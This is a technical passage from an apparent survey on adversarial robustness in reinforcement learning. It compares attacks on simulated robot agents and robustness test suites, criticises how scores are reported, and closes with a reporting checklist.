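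Nobody has published the same test for IMAP's blocker, which wins by getting in the way. A skilled blocker might beat even an excellent runner, since the game may not be fair to both sides. The 84% could reflect a flaw in the runner, ordinary skill in the blocker, or both. The same uncertainty applies to the GPT-4o reward, which explicitly encourages standing and blocking. If masking the opponent restored the runner's win rate in these cases too, that would be good evidence of a flaw. If the runner still lost, physical interference would be the likelier explanation.

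In games where players can gain by cooperating, the attacker alone can cause a victim's low score. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) gives an example from a coin-collecting game. Attackers trained only to lower the victim's score learned to collect no coins, which ruined the game for both players. Every victim scored zero, so the scores did not show which victims were more robust.

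Retraining the victim is another way to learn what weakness an attack has exposed. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner for a further 20 million steps, with half of the games against the attacker and half against a normal blocker. The attacker's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%, while the normal blocker's rose from 48% to 57%. The researchers then trained a new attacker from scratch against the retrained runner, and it won as often as the first one had, or slightly more. But retraining had removed the original weakness. The new attacker could no longer win by confusing the runner from a distance, and instead lay in its path and tripped it.

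Bui and colleagues report that victims retrained against their attackers also became much more resistant to attackers produced by other methods, which suggests the attacks exploited some of the same weaknesses. Retraining is harder with more robots. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), victims retrained against three attackers at once never settled on a stable policy and got worse at their normal task.

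## Common test suites for robust reinforcement learning

Win rates for the plain win-or-loss attacks on the YouShallNotPass runner differed by up to 35 percentage points, depending on who trained the attacker. A shared test suite could remove much of this disagreement by standardizing the tasks, the interference and the scoring. Researchers have published at least four suites since 2024, but only the newest includes results for a maze, and none includes results for the ant mazes or the sparse Fetch tasks.

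### What the suites cover

*RRLS*, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), varies the masses and friction of running robots. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers over sixty tasks and can interfere with almost any part of them. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) falsifies observations and tests filters meant to repair them. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) runs 17 robust learning algorithms through a common set of tests.

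| Suite | Tasks with published results | Reward | Interference | Score | Trained attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRLS | Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, a humanoid standing up | Dense | Changed masses and friction | Average and worst return over a grid of settings | In one side test |
| Robust-Gymnasium | HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper, Walker2d, two robot-arm tasks, a two-agent HalfCheetah | Mostly dense | Noise in observations, rewards and actions; changed physics and scenes | Return | No |
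| RoAd-RL | LunarLander, highway driving | Dense | False observations computed from gradients | Area under the budget curve | No |
| RobustRLlib | Three running robots, two point mazes, arm and hand tasks, driving and others | Dense except in the point mazes | Changed physics, noise, delays, opposed actions, changed scenes | Return or goals reached, rescaled | No |

### Average and worst case over a range of physics

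RRLS gives each robot a range of physical parameters, called an uncertainty set. The hardest sets vary three parameters at once. Ordinary values are in brackets.

| Robot | First parameter | Second parameter | Third parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | torso mass 0.1–3.0 (0.33) | front left leg mass 0.01–3.0 (0.04) | front right leg mass 0.01–3.0 (0.06) |
| HalfCheetah | friction 0.1–4.0 (0.4) | torso mass 0.1–7.0 (6.36) | back thigh mass 0.1–3.0 (1.53) |
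| Hopper | friction 0.1–3.0 (1.00) | torso mass 0.1–3.0 (3.53) | thigh mass 0.1–4.0 (3.93) |
| Walker | friction 0.1–4.0 (0.7) | torso mass 0.1–5.0 (3.53) | thigh mass 0.1–6.0 (3.93) |
| Humanoid standing up | torso mass 0.1–16.0 (8.32) | right foot mass 0.1–5.0 (1.77) | left thigh mass 0.1–8.0 (4.53) |

The suite also has an inverted pendulum with two varying masses, and a second family of sets in which forces push on the robots' bodies, as in Pinto and colleagues' work. By default, Zouitine and colleagues' code divides each parameter's range into ten, so three parameters produce 1,000 versions of a robot. The average score is the mean return over all versions, and the worst-case score is the lowest return on any version.

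Some of these robots are very strange, such as an ant whose front leg has 75 times its usual mass. The ordinary Hopper falls outside its own test range, because its torso has a mass of 3.53 and the range stops at 3.0.

Zouitine and colleagues trained five kinds of agent for five million steps each, with ten training runs per kind. TD3 is the undefended baseline. Domain randomisation draws new physics from the uncertainty set for each episode. M2TD3 trains an adversary to pick the physics with the lowest estimated return. RARL is Pinto and colleagues' method. NR-MDP trains an adversary that mixes its actions into the agent's. Each cell gives the worst-case return, then the average.

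| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Humanoid standing up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −124 / 2,600 | −546 / 2,351 | 69 / 733 | 114 / 2,965 | 64,577 / 100,533 |
| Domain randomisation | 20 / 7,501 | 2,211 / 6,170 | 245 / 1,688 | 1,318 / 4,611 | 64,887 / 110,940 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323 / 5,577 | 2,032 / 4,001 | 274 / 1,193 | 2,214 / 4,311 | 71,901 / 109,598 |
| RARL | 960 / 4,651 | −212 / 207 | 170 / 276 | 360 / 2,493 | 67,822 / 104,765 |
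| NR-MDP | −745 / 4,198 | −819 / 1,389 | 6 / 340 | 16 / 1,501 | 48,318 / 92,972 |

Domain randomisation has the best average score on every robot, and M2TD3 has the best worst-case score on every robot except HalfCheetah. The choice between them matters most on Ant, where domain randomisation averages 7,501 but scores only 20 on the worst version.

The paper's headline scores are rescaled so that TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1:

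(v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|

Averaged over the five robots, domain randomisation scores 0.52 in the worst case and 1.68 on average, and RARL scores 0.33 and −0.30. Rescaling makes the robots comparable but hides how badly every method does on some of them. A worst-case score of 1 on Hopper is a return of 274, less than the robot would earn by standing still for 300 steps. Either all five methods are poor, or nothing could hop well with that combination of friction and weight. The suite doesn't estimate the best achievable return on each version, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

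A worst-case score would be even less informative on a sparse task. If one of 1,000 versions of the task were impossible, every agent would have a worst-case score of 0. The share of versions in which the agent usually succeeds would be a better measure.

In a side test, Zouitine and colleagues ran the RARL and NR-MDP agents, each against the adversary it had trained with. On HalfCheetah, NR-MDP scored 10,990 and RARL scored −74. They warn against ranking the methods this way because the two adversaries have different powers. The warning is justified, since NR-MDP had the lowest worst-case return of any method on HalfCheetah when the physics changed.

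### Interference at every stage

Robust-Gymnasium's tasks come in eleven sets. They include point and ant mazes, the four Fetch tasks, a kitchen, and several tasks for dexterous hands. The user picks a task and adds one or more disruptors, which are modules that interfere with it:

- An observation disruptor changes the state or the reward that the agent receives.
- An action disruptor changes the agent's command before the robot executes it.
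- An environment disruptor changes the robot's body, the physics or the scene, for example by moving a table further from the arm.

The disruption can be random noise, an adversary's choice, a lasting change in the robot, or an outside disturbance. It can act at every step or only occasionally. In one test on Ant, gravity rises and falls between normal and double strength over successive training episodes. Some tasks support only certain types of disruption. For the Fetch tasks, Gu and colleagues list changes to the state, action and reward, but not to the physics.

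The disruptor acts during both training and testing in the "in-training" mode, but only during testing in the "post-training" mode, as in most of the attacks on fixed victims in earlier sections. PPO's score on HalfCheetah fell faster in the post-training mode, as expected. In-training scores are harder to interpret because interference can also change how well the agent learns. PCRPO, an algorithm for tasks with safety limits, did better on Walker2d with disturbances than without them.

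Reward noise that is negligible on a dense-reward task can exceed the entire reward on a sparse-reward one. Gu and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to HalfCheetah's rewards. Over 1,000 steps, the total noise has a standard deviation of about 3, which is small compared with a return of 5,000. Over 300 steps in a maze, the standard deviation would be about 1.7, which is larger than the single reward of 1 at the goal.

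The suite's adversary is a language model that reads the current state and reward and writes a false state for the agent. On Ant, it lowered PPO's score more than uniform noise from the same range did. But it is prompted to add noise when the reward has just gone up, and in a maze the reward goes up only when the ant reaches the goal, which is too late for the noise to stop it.

Gu and colleagues didn't run into these problems because they published no maze or Fetch results. Their appendices list the four Fetch tasks as supported, but the experiments there use HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and the two-agent HalfCheetah. The two robot-arm tasks in the main text, opening a door and lifting an object, come from Robosuite, another collection.

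### Area under the budget curve and conditional value at risk

Mohan and colleagues measure an agent's return at perturbation budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. Their score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the area for the same agent with no attack or defence. A score of 1 means the agent lost no return on average.

The spacing of the budgets affects this score. If straight lines join the five points, the two largest budgets account for 65% of its weight. An agent that loses nothing up to 0.01 and scores zero at 0.025 and 0.05 gets 0.35, and so does one that keeps about 32% of its return at every budget above zero. The ratio also becomes unstable when the clean return is small. For example, the PPO agent on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, got scores from −16.7 to 1.88. Mohan and colleagues rightly decline to treat its scores above 1 as robustness.

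RoAd-RL can also compute conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst episodes, such as the worst 10%. The paper reports no values for it. This measure suits dense tasks, where it can reveal a few disastrous falls behind a good average. On a task scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, it has a simple form. If a share f of episodes fail, the average over the worst share α is

1 − f/α, or 0 if f is at least α

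With α at 10%, an agent that fails 4% of the time gets 0.6. Agents that fail 10% and 90% of the time both get 0, so a fairly reliable robot gets the same score as a nearly useless one. The area under the budget curve works better on such tasks because it becomes an average success rate.

### Defences that do more harm than the attacks

RoAd-RL tests every combination of six agents, four attack settings (three attacks and no attack) and eight defence settings (seven defences and no defence), which gives 192 configurations. The agents use PPO, SAC or DQN, which learns Q-values for a fixed list of actions. Every defence filters the observation just before it reaches the policy. The scores below are for an attack that follows the gradient in ten small steps.

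| Agent | No defence | Temporal smoothing | Feature squeezing | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.989 | 0.993 | 0.911 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

Temporal smoothing averages the last three observations. It recovered about 40% of the score the SAC agent lost to the attack on LunarLander, but it nearly halved the SAC agent's score on the highway task, where the attack had done no harm. The abstract's claim that smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance" is therefore overstated.

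The attack detector replaces any observation it flags as suspicious with the last one it accepted. If it raises false alarms, the agent acts on old observations, which probably explains much of the damage. Feature squeezing rounds each number to one of 16 levels. Mohan and colleagues suggest that this suits images better than the eight precise numbers that describe a lander.

The published table omits one of the seven defences and the results without an attack, which would directly show the harm from each defence. Oddly, the PPO agent on the highway scores exactly 1.000 in all 21 combinations, which could mean that it learned to take the same action whatever it sees.

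RoAd-RL's attacks are weak compared with those used on the running tasks. None of them trains an attacker, so a score near 1 isn't good evidence of robustness, as the collapse of Robust-PPO on Walker2d showed. The attack budget also limits the change to each number in the observation for agents with discrete actions, but the overall length of the change for agents with continuous actions. On LunarLander, where the observation has eight numbers, the per-number limit allows a change up to 2.8 times as long, so the DQN agent faces a more powerful attacker than the SAC agent does.

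### A suite with maze results

RobustRLlib (October 2026) is the first of the four suites with published maze results. The policy pushes a ball, which can't fall over as an ant can. The score is the number of goals reached in 300 steps, which gives more information than a single success or failure. In the U-maze, a random policy reaches 0.23 goals and the ceiling is 5.5. Chen and colleagues rescale this range to 0–100, so each extra goal adds 19 points.

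They vary the ball's friction and motor strength and alter its actions by fixed rules, such as removing part of any movement towards the goal. They don't falsify observations in the maze. For the Fetch arm, they use the dense version of FetchReach and change only the arm's body and motors. Shared suites therefore still lack an equivalent of Zheng and colleagues' attacks on ant mazes and sparse FetchReach.

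Across 220 test settings, robust algorithms beat standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and 5.1 under the strongest. Off-policy algorithms, which reuse old experience, generally did better on the running robots, while on-policy algorithms, which learn from recent attempts, did better in the U-maze. Chen and colleagues suggest that frequent rewards make old experience more useful, while a maze requires the agent to discover a route. This is plausible, but the agents also trained for different numbers of steps, with one million for SAC, two million for PPO and about five million for ATLA.

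The suite's training conditions include a more direct test of reward timing. On Hopper, the software holds back the reward and delivers the accumulated amount every 4, 16, 32 or 64 steps. The robot, the physics and the total reward stay the same, so any difference in the trained agent comes from the delay. Even at 64 steps, a full episode has about 16 rewards, far more than a task that rewards the agent only for reaching the goal. Chen and colleagues test the resulting agents without interference, so the experiment measures learning rather than robustness. Testing those agents under attack would be an easy and useful extension.

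The suite also shows that a success rate can miss how much a controller strains a robot's joints. Two controllers for a robot arm each opened a drawer about 99.6% of the time under changed physics. The one trained with a penalty for straining the joints stayed within the permitted strain in 84% of episodes, while the one trained with domain randomisation alone exceeded it in every episode.

### Uptake

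Use of the suites seems limited so far. A later revision of the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* calls RRLS and Robust Gymnasium promising but young, with limited adoption. Robust Gymnasium's documentation describes the software as under development. RobustRLlib builds on Robust Gymnasium's interface for random noise, but the two projects share authors, so this is weak evidence of wider use. None of the four papers describes a public leaderboard like the one RobustBench keeps for image classifiers.

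The suites also lack a set of attackers trained separately against each victim, which is what specialists in observation attacks most need. The amount of computation Andam and colleagues needed for their search on just three running robots helps explain why no general suite uses such attackers as its standard test.

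## Why scores from different variants cannot be compared directly

Without a suite that trains attackers against each victim, comparisons of robots under such attacks have to rely on scores from separate papers, or from the dense and sparse versions of a task in one paper. These comparisons can be very misleading. On Walker2d, the SA-RL attack cut one agent's dense-reward score by 72% but another agent's sparse-reward score by only 11%, and the difference in reward is only one of several possible reasons for the gap.

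### One robot on two scales

Zheng and colleagues report that SA-RL lowered an undefended Walker2d agent's average from 4,472 to 1,253 on the dense task, and from 0.95 to 0.85 on SparseWalker2d. The two experiments differ in more than the victim's reward:

- The victims are different agents. One is a publicly released PPO agent, and the other learned to reach a finish line.
- A sparse episode ends when the robot crosses the line or falls. A dense one can give the attacker up to 1,000 steps.
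- The attacker's reward may differ too. The paper defines it by whether the victim "completes the task", which for a runner means going far enough, but gives no distance for the dense tasks.
- The results list a perturbation budget of 0.05 for the dense robot and none for the sparse one.

Researchers could compare the variants more cleanly by scoring the same episodes both ways. They could run one attack on one victim, log the robot's position at every step, and compute both the dense return and whether the robot crossed the line. Any difference would then come from the scoring. To see how the reward affects the attacker's search, they could also train one attacker on the dense reward and another on the sparse reward, both against that victim, then score each attacker both ways. Nobody seems to have published this test for the running robots.

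### Subtracting the score of a failure

A percentage drop treats zero as total failure, which is often wrong. Zheng and colleagues' FetchReach arm went from 0.99 without an attack to −0.10 under the strongest one, a drop of 110%. The arm can't lose more than all of its performance. It fell below zero only because a failed episode still pays the step costs. Subtracting the failure score fixes this:

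share kept = (A − F) / (C − F)

Here C is the clean score, A is the score under attack and F is the score of a complete failure. For FetchReach, F is −0.10, so the arm kept 0%. For SparseWalker2d, F is about −0.04, the score under the attack that stopped the robot every time. The agent attacked by SA-RL therefore kept 0.89/0.99, or 90%.

Dense tasks have no obvious failure score, F. The dense Walker2d agent lost 72% if F is 0, roughly what a robot earns by falling immediately, and 93% if F is 1,000, the alive bonus for standing still through a whole episode. Setting F to 1,000 on Hopper brings back the original problem, because the SA-RL attack cut the ordinary agent's score from 3,167 to 80, a loss of 142% on that scale. Any choice of F is a convention, so a paper should state which value it uses and report the raw scores.

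For a sparse task, reporting the success rate and the time taken separately is simpler. Neither measure requires a failure score, and a slow success no longer looks like a partial failure.

### Where the finish line is

The success rate depends on how far the robot has to go. VIME put HalfCheetah's goal five units from the start, and a later exploration task required an ant to travel seven. Zheng and colleagues describe their line only as "distant".

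In dense Walker2d, very different behaviours can produce the same score. Each step lasts 0.008 seconds, so an agent that scores 4,472, including 1,000 for staying up for all 1,000 steps, averages about 3.5 metres per second and covers about 28 metres. Under attack, it could score 1,253 by running at its usual pace and falling after 280 steps, about 8 metres from the start. It could also get that score by staying up for all 1,000 steps and shuffling forward 2 metres.

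With the line at 5 metres, the robot that ran and fell succeeds and the one that shuffled fails. With the line at 1 metre both succeed, and at 10 metres both fail. The same dense score can therefore correspond to a success or a failure, depending on the line and on how the attack worked. Researchers could avoid choosing an arbitrary line by plotting the share of episodes in which the robot passes each distance, for both dense and sparse victims.

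### FetchReach in two papers

Two papers can use the same task name for quite different tests. For example, a FetchReach arm that is not under attack scores 29.9 in Yin et al. and 0.99 in Zheng et al.

| | Yin and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 29.9 | 0.99 |
| Reward | 1 for each step on target, with a discount factor of 0.98 | About 1 for success, less a small cost per step |
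| Highest possible score | 31.8 | About 1 |
| Victims | Five DDPG agents trained on logged data | An undefended agent |
| Budget | 0.1 for each number | Not listed with the results |
| Attacker's access | The policy network | The state, with up to 5 million practice steps |
| Lowest score under attack | 1.9 | −0.10 |

Yin and colleagues' clean score of 29.9 is consistent with an arm that reaches the target after about two steps. In Zheng and colleagues' test, a failed episode receives a total penalty of 0.10. If that episode has the usual 50 steps, a clean score of 0.99 means the arm succeeds after about five steps. Both arms therefore reach the target almost immediately, and the thirtyfold difference in score comes from the scoring rules.

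The attacked scores are harder to compare. A score of −0.10 with no variation means the arm never reached the target, while a return of 1.9 could mean rare successes or late ones. Even if both papers had reported success rates, readers couldn't tell which attack was better, because the attackers had different access and perhaps different budgets. A fair comparison would test both attacks on the same arm under the same limits.

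### Scores near the floor

When an attacked agent barely works to begin with, a small change in its return can be a large percentage. On FetchSlide, Yin and colleagues' attack cut the DDPG agents' average return by 100%, while random noise raised it from 0.58 to 1.89, an apparent improvement of 226%. Measured as a share of the highest possible return, the drop from the attack was 1.8 percentage points on FetchSlide and 88 points on FetchReach.

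The victims' clean FetchSlide score is 0.58 ± 1.30 over five training runs. Returns on this task can't be negative, so 1.30 is the largest possible sample standard deviation for five scores averaging 0.58. It occurs only if one agent scores 2.9 and the other four score zero, which suggests that four of the five victims had not learned the task at all.

Researchers can fix this by setting a minimum clean score before the attacks begin, such as success in 90% of episodes, and leaving out victims that fall short. They should still report how many they left out, because often producing useless agents is itself a flaw in a training method.

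### What the spread of a success rate means

When each episode is a success or a failure, the standard deviation adds almost nothing to the average. Under SA-RL, the AntUMaze victim scored 0.32 ± 0.52. If a success scores 0.98 and a failure about −0.10, the success rate p is

p = (0.32 + 0.10) / (0.98 + 0.10) = 39%

The standard deviation then has to be 1.08 × √(0.39 × 0.61), or 0.53, almost exactly the published 0.52. It measures how much single episodes differ, and any attack that left a 39% success rate would produce the same value. The uncertainty in the average is much smaller. Its standard error over 1,000 episodes is 0.52/√1,000, or 0.016, which is about 1.5 percentage points in the success rate.

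That is precise enough to show that the ant failed more often than it succeeded, but not to separate the best attacks on some tasks. On SparseAnt, the victim scored 0.12 ± 0.42 under SA-RL and 0.10 ± 0.40 under the best IMAP attack. The difference of 0.02 is only about one standard error (0.018) from zero.

This calculation also treats each attacker as fixed, but retraining the same attack from a different random start gives a different attacker. If retrained attackers varied with a standard deviation of 0.05 (an invented figure), the standard error of the difference would rise to 0.073 with one attacker per method. Running a million episodes would barely help, because it would only measure the same two attackers more precisely. Training ten attackers per method would reduce the standard error to about 0.023.

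Small samples are also weak evidence that an agent never fails. If an agent has no failures in n episodes, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 3% after 100 episodes and 0.3% after 1,000.

### Hidden failures in dense averages

Dense scores can also conceal a success-or-failure pattern. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, the Robust-PPO agent on Walker2d normally scored 4,323, but under one version of SA-RL it scored 293 ± 900 over 20 episodes. Nineteen episodes of about 80 points and one normal run would produce these numbers, so the robot probably fell almost immediately in 95% of the episodes. That failure rate is more informative than the average, though with only 20 episodes, the true rate could be anything from about 75% to nearly 100%.

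The interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores, can hide such failures completely. Agarwal and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for summarising results over training runs and tasks, where one outlying run can distort an average. Andam and colleagues apply it to episodes instead. On a task scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, an agent that fails 20% of episodes would score 1, because all its failures fall in the bottom quarter.

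This could affect the ranking of defences on Walker2d. Under Robust Sarsa, RaC-Radial has an interquartile mean of 4,849 with a standard deviation of 2,002. That spread would fit a robot that scores 4,849 in 78% of episodes and falls almost immediately in the rest, for an ordinary mean of about 3,800. On the same assumption, WocaR with the SA penalty (4,444 ± 842) would fall in 4% of episodes and have an ordinary mean of about 4,300, which would rank it above RaC-Radial. The true distributions may be different, and reporting the share of episodes that end in a fall would show whether they are.

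### A weak attack looks like a robust victim

A high score under attack can mean that the victim is robust or that the attacker learned badly. Nakanishi and colleagues trained SA-RL attackers with two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and tested them on the same victims. The table shows the victim's average return.

| Victim | SA-RL trained with PPO | SA-RL trained with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Robust-PPO, Walker2d | 4,101 | 293 |
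| Robust-PPO, Hopper | 1,528 | 3,686 |
| ATLA-PPO, HalfCheetah | 3,504 | 5,232 |

Neither PPO nor SAC is always better for the attacker. The Walker2d agent would have appeared robust in a paper that used only PPO, and the Hopper agent would have appeared robust in one that used only SAC, even though both papers could accurately list SA-RL as the attack tested.

The attacker's training time also affects the victim's score. Zheng and colleagues' policy-coverage attack on the standing-up task was still improving after 2.5 million of its 5 million training steps. Andam and colleagues trained their SA-RL and PA-AD attackers for 2 million steps on other tasks. A plot of the victim's score against the attacker's training steps would show whether the attack was still improving when training stopped. If it was, the final score only reflects the damage the attacker had learned to do by then.

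### The same released agent in different hands

Attacks are easiest to compare when they target the same trained agent. Zheng and colleagues attacked publicly released agents, and the clean scores of their SA-PPO agents match those from the original 2020 tests almost exactly, including the standard deviations, so the agents are almost certainly the same. The attack budgets were also the same.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d |
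|---|---|---|
| None | 3,705 | 4,487 |
| Random noise, 2020 tests | 3,709 | 4,475 |
| Random noise, Zheng and colleagues | 2,710 | 4,465 |
| Robust Sarsa combined with MAD, 2020 tests | 1,224 | 2,076 |
| SA-RL, Zheng and colleagues | 1,826 | 3,927 |
| Best IMAP attack, Zheng and colleagues | 1,282 | 3,072 |

Robust Sarsa, the older attack, did the most damage to both agents. On Walker2d, it left the agent about 1,000 points lower than IMAP did and 1,850 lower than SA-RL did. Zheng and colleagues left it out partly because SA-RL had outperformed it in the paper that introduced SA-RL, but that ranking evidently doesn't hold for every agent. Unlike SA-RL, Robust Sarsa also needs access to gradients through the victim's policy. IMAP's 3,072 is therefore a fair result for an attacker without that access, but it shouldn't be treated as the agent's worst possible score.

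Even random noise lowered the Hopper agent's score by about 1,000 points in one paper and not at all in the other. The papers must have generated or applied the noise differently, although both describe it as random and use the same budget. Releasing the attack code along with the victim agents would make such differences easy to trace.

Scores are harder to compare when the papers have only the name of a defence in common. The table gives published results for WocaR, with the clean score followed by the lowest score under any attack.

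| Source | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 3,616 / 1,646 | 4,156 / 2,740 | 6,032 / 3,734 |
| Nakanishi and colleagues | 3,689 / 1,575 | 4,579 / 3,791 | 4,388 / 1,566 |
| Andam and colleagues | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 5,666 / −89 |

On Walker2d, WocaR kept 66%, 83% or 3% of its clean score, depending on the paper. The 3% comes from Andam and colleagues, who ran WocaR without its smoothness penalty. The missing penalty probably explains the low score better than their large number of attackers does, because WocaR with the penalty kept 93% against just as many. The name WocaR therefore covered two different training methods.

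### Choosing the best of several

Zheng and colleagues explain that large variation between training runs doesn't make an attack impractical, because an attacker who wants to break one robot can try many attacks and keep the best. Keeping the best attack is a sensible way to find a victim's weaknesses, but it makes a comparison of attack methods unfair if one method gets more attempts.

IMAP's best result on each sparse task is chosen from up to eight attacks (four bonuses, each with and without bias reduction), while SA-RL has only one. The researchers acknowledge that trying all eight takes eight times as many training samples. Part of the benefit of choosing the best of eight is luck. If eight equally strong attackers each ran for 1,000 episodes on SparseAnt, the lowest of the eight averages would typically be about 0.02 below their shared true average, which is as large as IMAP's whole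 advantage over SA-RL on this task.

Andam and colleagues made the search much more even. They trained 2,328 attackers against each victim, using the same 776 combinations of settings and three random starts for each combination. Even so, picking the lowest of so many averages exaggerates the damage slightly. If an agent's returns have a standard deviation of 1,500, the lowest of 2,328 equally strong attackers would score about 165 points below the true average over 1,000 episodes. In practice the attackers differ in strength, which makes the effect smaller. With 20 episodes, as in Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, picking the lowest of eight attacks could exaggerate the damage by almost 500 points. Researchers can remove this bias with little extra computation by choosing the attacker on one set of episodes and reporting its score on a new set.

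The victim agents are often selected too. Andam and colleagues chose agents with good clean scores from their training runs and discarded those that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers. They ran the full attack on the remaining agents and reported the best one, which shows what a method can achieve. Nakanishi and colleagues reported the median training run, which shows what someone should expect from training once. A method with very uneven results could therefore look excellent in the first paper and mediocre in the second.

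A full search for one victim took about 1,382 processor-hours, or roughly 36 minutes per attacker. Thirty attackers would need about 18 processor-hours, so a smaller research group could run a useful search and show how the lowest score changes as the number of attackers grows. If that score is still falling at 30 attackers, a larger search would probably lower it further.

### Changes to the simulator and the reward

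The standard robots have changed over the years but kept their names. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists 111 numbers in Ant's default observation for versions 2 and 3 of the task, 27 for version 4, which dropped the contact forces, and 105 for version 5, which restored most of them. A policy trained on observations of one size can't take observations of another size as input.

The same attack budget also allows a larger total change when the observation contains more numbers. With a cap of 0.15 on each number, an attacker can change the 111 numbers in version 2 by a Euclidean length of up to 1.58, about twice the 0.78 possible for the 27 numbers in version 4. However, changes to the contact readings may matter less than changes to the joint angles.

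The physics and rewards have also changed. Up to version 4, Walker2d's right foot had a friction of 0.9 and its left foot 1.9. Version 5 fixes this by using 1.9 for both, so the right foot slips less. This could change which gait an agent learns and how easily that gait fails. Version 5 also fixes the alive bonus by no longer giving it on the step when the robot falls, but this deserves less attention because it changes a normal episode's return by at most 1 point.

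Meta-World, the collection of robot-arm tasks used to test RAT, has changed its reward functions. The second version caps the reward at 10 points per step. If episodes last 500 steps, the return of 2,052 that a RAT-trained arm kept on Faucet Close is 41% of the maximum. The original rewards had no common scale across tasks, so the same return under them could reflect a different level of performance.

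The minimum remedy is to name the exact version. It is better to rerun at least one older victim and one older attack on the new version, so that readers can separate the effect of the software from that of the method.

### Attacks that leave no way to succeed

Some attacks are so strong that no agent could succeed under them. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. An agent that loses nearly all its sensor information can still recover on open ground, but the same loss on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible, even with unlimited training. A robust agent should avoid the bridge if there is another route, but if there isn't, the attack makes the task unsolvable.

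Unsolvable tasks distort sparse-reward scores more than dense-reward scores. If no victim can cross the bridge, all of them score zero when the reward is given only at the far side, so their scores can't be used to rank them. A dense reward would still give some credit for progress towards the bridge, but that credit would reflect the victims' behaviour before the attack makes a difference.

Schott and colleagues define an attack as α-reward-preserving if, for every state and action,

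Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α (Q_clean − Q_worst)

Each Q is the return that the best possible policy could collect from that point, where the policy may adapt to whatever attack it faces. Q_clean is this return without an attack, Q_worst is the return under the strongest permitted attack, and Q_attack is the return under the attack in question. For example, the best agent might solve a maze 95% of the time without an attack and never under the strongest one. If α is 0.6 and discounting is ignored, an attack qualifies only if an agent trained to cope with it could still succeed at least 57% of the time.

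The value of α also determines how cautious a trained agent becomes. The agent switches to a safer route roughly when the gain in the worst case is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss in normal conditions. If the safer route normally earns 1 point less, it must earn at least 1.5 points more in the worst case at α = 0.6, but only about 0.43 more at α = 0.3. In a small grid with a single rewarded goal, an agent using ordinary worst-case planning avoided the path to the goal, while an agent planning with α = 0.3 reached the goal.

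Nobody knows the best possible policy for a real robot task, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the agent instead. It trains a value function that takes the size of the attack as an input. At each step, it uses this function to evaluate 40 sizes, each 75% of the one before, and picks the largest that preserves enough reward. It draws the training attack from a range around this size, so the agent meets weak attacks in fragile situations and stronger ones elsewhere.

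One experiment used version 5 of HalfCheetah and started from a trained SAC agent. After 30 million more steps, the agent trained with α = 0.6 scored higher than agents trained against attacks of constant or random strength, both with no attack and at every attack strength tested. Agents trained at one constant strength did well mainly at that strength. The ranking of two defences can therefore change with the test budget, which is a good reason to report scores over a range of budgets.

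Budgets also can't be compared by their numbers alone, because they may measure the change to the observation differently. Schott and colleagues limit the overall length of the change (its L2 norm), and their main training setting uses 0.3. The usual HalfCheetah test limits the change in each of the observation's 17 numbers to 0.15, which allows an overall length of up to 0.62. If both tests scale observations in the same way, the 0.3 budget allows a smaller overall change than the 0.15 budget.

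The method may be harder to apply to sparse-reward robot tasks, since all of its robot experiments used a dense reward. It needs accurate values to estimate how much reward remains, and Yin and colleagues argue that sparse rewards make learned values inaccurate. The reference policy is also a copy of the agent, so if the agent can't solve the task, the method can't distinguish impossible attacks from possible ones.

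To test more directly whether a task is still solvable under attack, researchers can hold the attack fixed, train a new agent under it and report that agent's score beside the victim's. If the victim succeeds 5% of the time and the new agent 90%, the task was solvable and the victim was vulnerable. If both succeed 5% of the time, the attack may have made the task impossible, although the new agent's training could also have failed.

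### A reporting checklist

Agarwal and colleagues' 2021 guidance recommends confidence intervals and plots of the whole distribution of scores, because averages over a few training runs are unreliable. Robustness tests need the same information for attackers as well as victims. A useful report would include:

1. The exact task and simulator versions, the full reward, the rules that end an episode and the position of the goal.
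2. The number of victims trained and whether the results come from all of them, the median or the best.
3. The clean score, the score of a complete failure and the highest possible score, with a minimum clean score fixed in advance.
4. The success or fall rate and the time taken, even on dense tasks.
5. Results at several budgets, with the units, the scaling of the observations and whether the limit applies to each number or to the whole change.
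6. What each attacker can see, what reward it learns from, how long it trains, and how many settings and random starts each method gets.
7. The strongest attacker's score on new episodes, alongside the score of a typical attacker.
8. Separate estimates of the variation between victims, between attackers and between episodes.
9. The score of a new agent trained under the same attack, at least when every victim fails.
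10. The result of every episode, with the robot's final position, so that readers can apply their own finish line or failure score.
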